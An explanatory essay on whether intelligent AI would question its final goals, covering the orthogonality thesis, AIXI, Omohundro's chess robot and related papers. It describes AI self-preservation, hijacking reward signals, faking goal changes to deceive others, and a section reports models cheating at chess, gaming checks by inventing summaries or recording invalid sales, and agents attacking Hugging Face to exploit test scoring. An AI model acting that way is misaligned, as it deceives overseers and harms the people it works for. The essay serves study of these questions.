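Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of a real system. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that favours environments a computer can simulate quickly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops an approximation for testing actual agents. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition need not be a practical test. Similarly, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. This defence is reasonable, but researchers still cannot use the formula to determine whether a given AI system is more generally intelligent than a person.

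A more serious problem is that an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, which makes little difference to long strings. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a few bits can change the scores a lot. Suppose that on another machine, environments A, B and C take 1, 5 and 6 bits. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.38, which reverses their ranking although neither has changed.

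Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI give a high probability to an environment in which any departure from some chosen pattern of behaviour leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. As long as AIXI sticks to the pattern, this environment is indistinguishable from an ordinary one, so AIXI never gets evidence against it. AIXI will follow the pattern as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it, and can end up with almost the lowest possible score on a different machine. There are also machines on which an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. The commenter's "unambiguously superintelligent" is therefore too strong, unless we assume a sensible reference machine.

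Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Alexander and Hutter propose that an environment and its mirror image should be equally complex, but they also show how to modify any machine to meet this condition, so it doesn't single one out. They mention a more optimistic view, that the measure depends on the choice of machine because there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program. But then a measure is general only relative to someone's choice of what counts as simple.

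AIXI has one very stable final goal, which is to receive high rewards, because reward is part of its input alongside its observations. If its operators reward it for making paperclips, making them is only an instrumental goal, and AIXI would stop if it found a way to take over the reward signal. It is therefore not an example of an agent with a stable goal of making paperclips. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent. They add that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

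### Chollet's alternative

Legg and Hutter judge intelligence only by how well an agent performs, and they accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would be intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Leike and Hutter note that a program can get close to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do over a long enough initial period, because later rewards count for little in their version of the measure.

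The AI researcher François Chollet rejected this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is not evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is, by this definition, more intelligent than the one that needed a million. A table of memorised answers would not count as intelligent however well it performed, because it learns nothing.

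Chollet also wanted comparisons with humans to be fair, so he proposed testing systems on tasks that require only knowledge people have from early in life, such as basic counting and geometry and the facts that objects persist and agents pursue goals. He followed this idea in his ARC puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The choice of human-like starting knowledge can be criticised as arbitrary, much like the choice of a reference machine. But it is more relevant to human-like general intelligence than the choice of a machine that happens to make certain programs short.

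Chollet's definition is closer than Legg and Hutter's to what people usually admire in a quick learner, but it also leaves out the ability that matters most to Müller and Cannon, which is the ability to consider whether a goal is worth pursuing. The tasks come with their own standards of success, so a system can learn them efficiently without that ability. A measure that credited changing a final goal would need a way to tell improvements from mistakes, and neither efficiency nor expected reward provides one.

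## Must an agent that looks beyond its task also question its goal?

Unlike AIXI-tl, any system that people could build has to ignore almost everything, so it needs a way to pick out what matters. Müller and Cannon's strongest argument starts from this need. A chess program becomes dangerous only if it considers things off the board, and they ask why an agent that can do that could not also consider whether winning matters.

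### Frames

AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. In the general sense that Müller and Cannon use, it is the problem of specifying what an agent should consider in a given situation. An agent's frame is the set of facts and options that it treats as relevant. An ordinary chess program's frame, which its programmers choose in advance, contains the board, the pieces and the legal moves, but not the computer that runs the program or even what the pieces look like. Searching a thousand times more positions would improve the program's moves, but it wouldn't add the computer's power supply to the frame.

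People change frames easily. In Müller and Cannon's example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. The adult might also feel obliged to stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon consider this ability an important feature of general intelligence, and quote Douglas Hofstadter's remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that intelligence can "jump out of the task" and survey what it has done.

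### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) began his paper on the tendencies he called "drives" by claiming that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. The robot's function rewards it only for winning as many games as possible against good players.

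The robot has much the same instrumental goals as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Omohundro compared the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its utility function counts against it. It needs computing power, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would even resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well as chess.

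In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his website Self-Aware Systems, Steve Omohundro explained that he chose chess as his example goal because it is simple and seems harmless. He thought the same reasoning applied to almost any simple goal, apart from odd ones such as turning oneself off. He wanted designers to give autonomous systems goals that include the interests of others, and did not conclude that nobody should build such systems.

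Müller and Cannon agree that such a computer would be dangerous, but they point out that it becomes dangerous by looking beyond chess. It has to understand that it needs electricity, that the roboticist has intentions and that tutors expect to be paid. It also has to represent itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes that the reinforcement learning agents of its time, which learned from rewards, might be unable to become superintelligent because they didn't model themselves. An agent that doesn't model itself can't protect or improve its own hardware.

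Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a research project's blog post, goes further and argues that Omohundro's story makes no sense for a chess program, because programmers define the program's goal relative to a search space, the game of chess, and the goal has no meaning outside it. More computing power therefore couldn't lead the program to pursue the goal by other means. The post says that imagining a program with a larger search space begs the question, because that space already contains the dangerous actions. For example, it should surprise nobody if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants is taught chess and kills its opponent.

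This is a good objection to the idea that chess skill alone leads to bank robbery. It is much weaker when applied to systems that can act in many domains from the start, since even by the post's account, such systems are likely to find the tactics Omohundro feared.

### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general to illustrate the difference between instrumental and general intelligence. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes. She must decide which goals matter now, and she may realise that she should lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that calling both "problem solving" misses the difference between optimising within one frame and moving between many.

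Müller and Cannon think arguments for existential risk often start with a soldier, who keeps to a given task, and end with a general, who looks beyond it. For example, the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that a robot doesn't need built-in self-preservation, because it would realise that it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Müller and Cannon reply that an AI that can realise this can already look beyond its task, and they see no reason why it couldn't reflect on its goals too.

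But the general gives up the battle *because* she wants to win the war. She changes an instrumental goal, winning the battle, and never asks whether her final goal, winning the war, is worth pursuing. A paperclip maximiser would have to change its instrumental goals too, for example by closing a factory that had become inefficient.

The adult who lets the child win may also have wanted a pleasant afternoon all along. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter pointed out that another parent might consider the wider picture, decide that the child needs to learn that the world is hard, and play to win. People care about many things at once. A player who leaves the game to help an injured neighbour may look more like someone questioning a goal, but may have cared more about the neighbour than about chess before the game began.

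### What could AlphaGo+++ think?

Müller and Cannon's most detailed example is "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. They list fourteen thoughts it might have. They say the standard argument needs four of these to be accessible to the system:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its human opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Its chances improve the more it dominates the world.
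- Its chances would also improve if it killed all humans.

The other ten thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible. They include that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that AlphaGo+++ is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering and violations of rights, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI that can recognise what is relevant would stop at the first four, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary." They suggest there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited consideration of goals, and leave open whether engineers could build something in between.

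Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A proposition is weakly accessible to an agent that can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also come to accept it. He agrees that all these thoughts must be weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because they are accessible to humans. But as an agent becomes more intelligent, it can become less likely to accept a false proposition, such as his example that the moon is made of green cheese.

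Häggström argues that some of the ethical thoughts are false from the point of view of an agent that wants only to win at Go. For this agent, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans would not change the number of wins, then doing so has zero utility, and the agent would be wrong to call it negative. He says the same about the thought that, all else being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

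His reading gives mixed results for the rest of the list, as these examples show.

| Thought on the "inaccessible" list | What an agent that wants only Go wins could conclude |
|---|---|
| Stabbing the human hurts them, so the agent should avoid it, everything else being equal | It does hurt them, but that alone is no reason to avoid it |
| Some things are more important than winning at Go | False |
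| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | True, because inconsistent goals could make the agent undo its own work |
| Some goals are better than others | True, because wanting to win leads to more wins than wanting to lose |

The line between thoughts the agent would accept and thoughts it would reject is therefore not arbitrary, because it depends on what helps the agent win. Müller and Cannon drew the line in a slightly different place. But this reply works only if "better" means better for the agent's own goal. Häggström admits that the word might have another meaning if there are objective moral truths. Whether knowing those truths would motivate an agent is a separate dispute.

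In the online discussion, Müller said he interprets the orthogonality thesis as implying that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A commenter replied that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. Bostrom's wording supports the commenter, because it covers which goals can be combined with which levels of intelligence and doesn't restrict what an agent can think about. Defenders of the thesis can therefore accept that AlphaGo+++ could have all fourteen thoughts, as long as it could keep its goal of winning at Go.

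### If everyone's lives depended on a game

Another commenter tried to show that a sensible person could agree with the way Müller and Cannon divide the list. In the commenter's thought experiment, someone has locked everyone in the world in secret prisons and put you in a lifelike simulation, where the other "people" are not conscious. If white wins on a Go board in the simulation, everyone goes free, but if black wins, everyone, including your children, will be tortured forever. You are certain of all this.

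The commenter would gladly bribe the simulated person playing black, make sure nobody turned him off, and seek as much power as possible. Stabbing a simulated person would hurt nobody. He would keep promises when his reputation affected his chances, but he wouldn't value honour for its own sake. He couldn't think of anything more important than white winning. He understands every thought on the list, but the ethical ones don't stop him.

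The story makes single-minded behaviour easy to understand, but it gives the player an excellent reason to care about the game. If he asked himself why winning matters, he would have an answer, whereas AlphaGo+++ has none. The story shows that an agent can look far beyond the board and still pursue only a win, but not that it would keep doing so if winning served no further purpose. The commenter says he included the prisoners only because his readers have ordinary human desires. A real Go maximiser wouldn't need such a story, because its designers could make it indifferent to suffering. He expects it could answer quiz questions about consciousness and suffering correctly without caring about either.

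He also argues that even if reflection would end such indifference, a view he doesn't share, a superintelligence might be too busy to reflect in time to protect people. It could destroy all life, fill galaxies with supercomputers and prove theorems about Go for 30 million years before it considered that Go doesn't matter.

A third commenter compared an AI with a built-in utility function to a traveller with a map and a route finder. Someone lost in an unfamiliar region has to think hard about where they are and which way to go, but these tools make much of that thinking pointless. The commenter thought that the utility function similarly gives every option a number, with higher numbers being better, so the AI still has to think about what its actions will lead to, but not about what it wants. On this view, people reflect on their goals partly because they lack such a function.

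Someone else answered that an AI without such a utility function doesn't have the map either. People can easily confuse describing an agent *as if* it maximised a utility function with finding that function inside it. The comparison works for agents designed like Omohundro's robot, but we can't infer from it whether future AI systems will be designed that way.

### Deciding whether to leave the board

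Suppose an agent values only winning, and its best move gives it a 0.60 probability of winning. It could instead act outside the game, such as by bribing its opponent. If the bribe works, the agent wins with probability 0.9, and if the bribe fails, it loses.

If the bribe has an 80% chance of working, offering it gives the agent a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 probability of winning, so the agent offers it. If the bribe has a 50% chance of working, that probability is only 0.45, so the agent plays its best move instead. The bribe is the better option whenever its chance of working is more than two in three.

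Once the agent has estimated the probabilities, its ranking of these options depends only on its goal. If the agent also cared about honesty, and counted offering a bribe as a loss of 0.2, the first bribe would be worth 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, and the agent would play its best move instead. It would still predict outcomes just as well. Omohundro recommended this sort of change when he suggested adding the interests of others to the utility function.

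The calculation also suggests an answer to Müller and Cannon's question about where the AI's realisations would stop. Suppose the agent could spend some of its playing time considering whether winning matters, and the lost time would reduce its probability of winning from 0.60 to 0.59. If it values only winning, it has no reason to do so. Whether winning matters may be an important question in other senses, but it is not relevant in the way the bribe is, because the bribe affects the chance of winning.

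However, the calculation assumes that the agent has already thought of bribery and reflection as options, and coming up with options is the hardest part. In chess, the rules determine the options, usually a few dozen legal moves. An agent acting in the world has no such list. It could bribe the opponent, distract her, study her past games, ask for a postponement or buy the building. It can't work out a probability for every possible action or know exactly how useful a line of thought will be before pursuing it, so it needs habits that bring promising options to mind.

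Müller and Cannon's argument is most convincing when applied to these habits. To find good options outside a task, an agent often has to ask what the task is for. The general finds the option to retreat because she asks what the battle is for. AlphaGo+++ might ask why it wants money (to pay a bribe), why it wants to pay a bribe (to win), and why it wants to win. An agent that asks what everything else is for would need some special reason not to ask the same about its final goal. So an agent with broad enough planning ability would plausibly at least be able to question that goal.

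Even so, this claim describes how designs are likely to work and is not logically necessary. Engineers might build one component that suggests actions and another that ranks them by their chance of achieving a fixed goal. They could then make the first much more imaginative without changing the second. Reflection might lead an agent to change its final goal, but an agent that asked why it wants to win might also find no further goal to judge winning by, and keep trying to win.

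Another commenter distinguished being able to move between frames from thinking maturely about values. An agent might be very skilled at finding new perspectives but use that skill as a lawyer would, to defend what it already believes and dismiss arguments whose conclusions it dislikes.

Müller himself was unsure that people can learn what a machine would do by imagining what they would do if they had its utility function. He said that anyone who describes AI as instrumentally intelligent should give a more detailed account, based on the machines people are building and not just on rational choice theory.

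### AI agents that left their tasks

Researchers have found that some of these machines look beyond a task to succeed at it. Between 10 January and 13 February 2025, Palisade Research ran hundreds of trials with each AI model it tested, telling the models to win at chess against Stockfish, a very strong engine. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the models played black and entered their moves through a computer's command line. They could therefore do other things on the computer too. The researchers also gave them a "scratchpad", a text box for thinking before each move (Schneier on Security, *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, 2025).

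OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat at chess in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, either by interfering with the game or by getting help from a chess engine. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"* adds that o1-preview succeeded in 6% of trials and that R1 never did. Of the seven models, only these two tried to cheat without hints from the researchers. Slightly older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed prompting, as TIME also reported.

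Stockfish was much better at chess than the language models, but it couldn't consider anything else. The language models could act outside the game because they could already write commands and understand what a computer does. This fits the argument in the 2018 blog post that off-board tactics depend on a large search space rather than skill at the game. Nobody had to build that space specially for chess, so Omohundro's readers no longer have to imagine it.

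One chess environment is limited evidence about how AI agents behave in general. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) describe the chess study as a single toy setting and test models in eight others. They count a model as gaming its specification if it does something its developers or users didn't intend but that scores highly. In one setting, a model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and the automatic check looks only for an answer in the right format. The model games the test if it invents a summary without saying the article is missing. In another setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

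Every leading model in the study gamed its tasks at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In four pairs of models, the version with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version it was based on. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

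Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did before acting. They thought more reasoning might make a model reconsider an instinctive shortcut or help it find one. All six models they compared gamed their tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped in three cases. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. So the results don't show that longer reasoning reliably makes these models reconsider. They are less informative about how a model comes to think of an option, because some settings present the option to it. In one multiple-choice test, for example, the researchers tell the model which wrong answer will score best.

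A more serious case followed. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the research nonprofit METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had gone outside a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face in an effort to learn how to exploit the test's scoring.

All this is evidence that AI agents can widen their frames to complete a task. It is much weaker evidence on whether they can question their goals, because nobody measured that. An agent that wondered whether winning mattered and decided to continue could behave exactly like one that never wondered. Choosing not to cheat doesn't show that an agent questioned its goal either. In the 63% of trials in which o1-preview didn't try to cheat, it may not have thought of cheating, it may have expected cheating to fail, or its training may have made it reluctant.

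When o1-preview was losing a game, it wrote in its scratchpad that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". If this text reflects how it chose its next action, it had considered fairness and set it aside. In Häggström's terms, the thought of playing fairly was weakly accessible to it. But it was interpreting its instructions, and it didn't ask whether winning was worth anything.

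## Would an agent that examined its final goals change them?

An AI might someday do what o1-preview did not, and ask whether its final goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis could still be true of such an AI, but its defenders would have to explain why asking makes no difference. Müller and Cannon list four explanations they might give:

- Intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals.
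- They can, but they would not.
- They would reflect on their goals but never revise them.
- They would revise their goals but not act on the revision.

Müller and Cannon think all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees with them about two of the four. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. He also thinks it would act on any revision, because AI researchers understand a system's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. A machine that announced a new goal but kept making paperclips would still have the goal of making paperclips.

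He is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, and the answer may depend on its design. People seem to find it useful to step back and consider their lives as a whole, and they do so more than other animals. "Extrapolating wildly", as he puts it, a superintelligence might do it even more. Because he is unsure about this, his defence of the orthogonality thesis depends on the remaining explanation, that a superintelligence which reflected on its final goal would rarely or never revise it.

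### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips each would lead to. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and only a million by switching, it keeps its goal.

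An ecosystem preserver would refuse to become a paperclip maximiser for the same reason. This is why Bostrom included goal-content integrity among the goals that very different agents would share. Dung argues that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal but would normally have no motive to change it, because changing it would get the superintelligence less of what it currently wants.

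The argument makes a less obvious assumption about time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon its goal without being instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have. Until an agent abandons a goal, it has not failed to achieve it, and afterwards it no longer has to pursue that goal. They do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

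In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one. The paper's answer is that a goal is not like other means, because throwing away the paint would leave Marian with a goal she cannot achieve, while giving up the goal would not.

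What Marian should do depends on how she evaluates the future. Suppose a finished wall is worth 1 to her today and an unfinished one 0. If she judges tomorrow by today's goal, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0, so she presses it. If she judges tomorrow by whatever goal she will have then, the unfinished wall gives her no reason to press the button. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that judges the future this second way might have a different incentive, to give itself very easy goals.

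If Southan and colleagues are right, rationality alone does not require goal-content integrity, though it still applies to agents that judge the future by their present goals. Southan found it plausible that people will build such agents, but noted that this is a claim about likely designs, not about every possible superintelligence. The claim seems fairly safe for systems that carry out long projects. A company that wants an AI to spend a year developing a drug will not want it to be indifferent to losing that goal after a few months.

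### When an agent gains by changing its goal

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may have a reason to change it. In the full version of Häggström's paperclip-heap example, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

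Häggström adds that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory. Philosophers and AI researchers developed that theory partly with agents in mind that could make themselves immune to blackmail, since threatening an agent is pointless if it is known to refuse.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, collect many cases in which an agent might change its final goal. They say three conditions probably hold in most of these cases: the agent expects the change to be good by the standard of its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

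In one of their cases, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it, but once she has been nice, it would gain nothing by rewarding her. The AI might therefore change its goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips if Alice is nice and 30 if she is mean, and rewarding her would leave it with 20 fewer. Alice expects it to break its promise, so she is mean and it makes 30. But suppose it visibly alters its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 50 paperclips. Rewarding Alice then leaves it with 80, while cheating is worth 100 − 50 = 50. Alice can see that it will keep its promise, so she is nice, and it ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 30.

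The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser with roughly human intelligence that fears its programmers will turn it off. It gives the programmers' desires as much weight as paperclips, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

This story is encouraging, but the AI's reasons for the change are fragile. Miller and colleagues point out that the AI would have done better, by its original standard, to fake the change. They also describe changes with no moral appeal. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips so that the enemies will produce lots of them to hurt it.

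A series of such changes can turn a goal into its opposite. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and that both come to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that fighting would leave the allies with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave them with 50 thumbtacks and no paperclips. They give in because they value 50 items more than 20, and the former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was bad for paperclips, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

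Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong version, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weak version, this is possible in at least one environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. They think the full thesis applies to an AI that is by far the most powerful agent, because it doesn't need anyone's trust. So bargaining gives an AI a reason to take on human concerns while it still needs people's cooperation, but little reason if it first becomes powerful with its original goal intact.

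### The circle in the argument

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure, and switch goals. Häggström answered that if an AI did this, its final goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips.

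He concedes that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a final goal of making paperclips can be stable. That assumption would be false if there were objective moral truths that motivated anyone who knew them. It would also be false if the agent had any standard besides the goal itself for judging it.

Miller and colleagues reason similarly about "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own internal measure of success. If an AI built to make paperclips discovers that it can simply raise the number in its memory, they say its final goal was always to raise that number and its designers were mistaken about it. This explanation may be right, but as with the woman brought up to count sand, it would fit any change of goal.

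The circle weakens predictions about real systems more than it weakens the claim that an unshakeable agent is possible. AIXI judges everything by expected reward and would never give that standard up, so the idea of such an agent is coherent. But an AI that people actually build might not have a single standard of this kind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that AI takeover scenarios tend to involve an agent with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals. Today's language models learn from texts that express many different human values, and their answers to different prompts may seem to imply inconsistent values.

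If a system has several values, it is unclear which it would use to judge a change to the others. But a model's inconsistent answers are weak evidence that it has several values, because it may be able to express many points of view without holding any of them, just as a novelist can write convincing villains.

### Do people revise their final goals?

Müller and Cannon use human examples to argue that general intelligence can change goals. They think someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it. People often reflect when two goals conflict and they have to decide which matters more. They can also imagine moral progress and consider changes that would transform what they care about. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's example of wondering what life as a vampire would be like.

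Several people in the online discussion of the paper replied that humans change only their instrumental goals. Someone who wants chocolate may read about its fat content and decide against it, because they care more about being thin. A child raised to make paperclips might make them to survive, or to see its mother's happy face, and stop after leaving home. We don't have to suppose that a final goal has changed in either case.

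Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic biological drives, like those for food and oxygen. People don't revise their goal of breathing, so they would be no different from a paperclip maximiser in this respect. But a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and hunger strikers pursue a political cause at the expense of food. They still have a drive to eat, but it doesn't explain what they are trying to achieve. The cause may ultimately serve some other drive, such as a need for other people's respect. Without independent evidence of that drive, though, this is the same reasoning as saying that Lindenfors's reformed AI had a different goal all along.

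Dung's other reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of human motivation. Humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI even if they are not in humans. Müller and Cannon's evidence would then show that some general intelligences revise their final goals, which is compatible with others never doing so.

Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals comes from confusion. People don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out ambitions until one feels right. A superintelligence that keeps making paperclips, by contrast, would know its final goal. He thinks the closest human equivalent to such an agent may be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

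Many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, so the addict is an awkward example of someone who knows what he wants. But he is a good example of a desire that survives a person's own judgement against it, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis need. Häggström did not think he had settled the matter. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), he included "the messy case of human motivations" among four challenges to the theory he defends, but called the criticisms far from conclusive.

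Müller conceded that he and Cannon had no theory of goals and how they relate to each other. He allowed that goals might form a hierarchy, and that an agent might need some immovable goal to judge anything at all. This gap is serious because, without such a theory, the same life story can be evidence that a person's final goal changed or that it stayed the same.

The human evidence may still matter in practice. People do change what they devote their lives to, partly by thinking about it, and a similar change in an AI would be important whether we called the goals involved final or instrumental. If an AI stopped making paperclips because it had found a better way to satisfy some deeper aim, the people it spared would care more about what that aim was than about whether making paperclips had been a final goal.

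### Specifying goals and making them cohere

Under goal-content integrity, an agent seems to have only means left to reason about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some philosophers have argued that practical rationality consists only of taking suitable means to one's ends. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the orthogonality thesis with David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. On this view, an AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not conclude that they are pointless.

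Other philosophers think people reason about ends all the time. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams the especially strong view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, you reason practically when you decide whether to go to Paris and what you want from the trip, but working out that a train will get you there is just reasoning about trains.

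David Wiggins and Henry Richardson explained how such reasoning can work. Many ends are too vague to have means until someone makes them more specific. Suppose two parents want their daughter to have a good education. They visit a school with excellent exam results and realise that if she left it hating books, they wouldn't call her education good. They have worked out part of what their end is, rather than found a means to it.

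They may also want her to live at home and learn Greek, but find that no nearby school teaches it. They then have to adjust these goals to make them compatible, perhaps by deciding that they valued Greek for the contact with a distant culture, which she could also get from Chinese. They can do this well or badly, give reasons for it, and notice mistakes. They don't need one supreme goal by which to judge the rest, because they can check each goal against the others.

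Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, applied this idea to Bostrom's scenario. Goals that are good for humans seem too complex for programmers to write down, so a superintelligence might have to learn them. Petersen argued that an AI that learns complex final goals must in effect reason about its own goals. He added that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning about how to make goals cohere could therefore include other agents' goals, and so be ethical.

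The part about learning is more convincing than the part about other agents. An AI that copies itself may well find it hard to distinguish itself from its copies. But all the copies of a paperclip maximiser want paperclips, so it could treat their goals as its own without giving anything up. Humans want things that conflict with its goal, and the blurry boundary between the AI and its copies gives it no reason to adopt human goals too. Petersen claimed only that the reasoning *could* be ethical. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he listed an unsolved difficulty, which is that judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard.

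*Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* argues that an agent can work out the means to a final end only if it regards that end as good in itself. If so, an agent that can plan already has a view about the value of its goal, and might discover that the view is mistaken. But chess programs find effective moves without regarding winning as good. Either the paper's claim is false of machines, or chess programs do not engage in instrumental thought in the paper's sense, in which case a machine could be dangerous without instrumental thought.

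### Updating desires

The mathematics of decision theory allows an agent to change its goals in response to new evidence, as Vassend (2021) points out in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* The theory usually tells agents to update their beliefs and leaves their desires fixed. But an agent chooses by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its utility and adding up the results, so it could change the utilities instead and keep the probabilities.

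For example, suppose you think rain and sun are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to you if it rains and 3 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 12 if it doesn't. Leaving it has the higher expected utility, 6 against 4.5. You then hear a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before sun.

| | Probability of rain | Umbrella (rain, sun) | No umbrella (rain, sun) | Expected utility: umbrella | Expected utility: no umbrella |
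|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | 1/2 | 6, 3 | 0, 12 | 4.5 | 6 |
| After updating beliefs | 2/3 | 6, 3 | 0, 12 | 5 | 4 |
| After updating utilities | 1/2 | 8, 2 | 0, 8 | 5 | 4 |

Raising the probability of rain from 1/2 to 2/3 makes taking the umbrella the better choice. Leaving the probability at 1/2 but multiplying the utilities for rain by 4/3 and those for sun by 2/3 gives the same expected utilities. Vassend also says there are good arguments for updating utilities as well as probabilities, and that nothing justifies updating only probabilities.

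Müller and Cannon cite him to show that revising goals has played only a small role in decision theory. In the umbrella example, someone who updates their utilities makes the same choice as someone who updates their beliefs, and neither starts to care about anything new. A paperclip maximiser could do its calculations either way and still fill the world with paperclips. Decision theory therefore allows goals to change but does not specify which changes would be improvements.

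### Which goals could reflection change?

How much an agent could do by specifying its goals and making them cohere depends on what its goals are like.

| Final goal | What there is to reason about | How far the goal could move |
|---|---|---|
| One exact quantity, such as a number in a computer's memory | Only means | Not at all, unless changing it would increase the quantity |
| One vague goal, such as making paperclips | What counts as a paperclip | Probably not far |
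| Several goals that can conflict, such as profit, honesty and safety | What each requires, and which should give way | Possibly a long way |
| Doing what certain people want | What those people want | The AI's plans could change completely while its final goal stayed the same |

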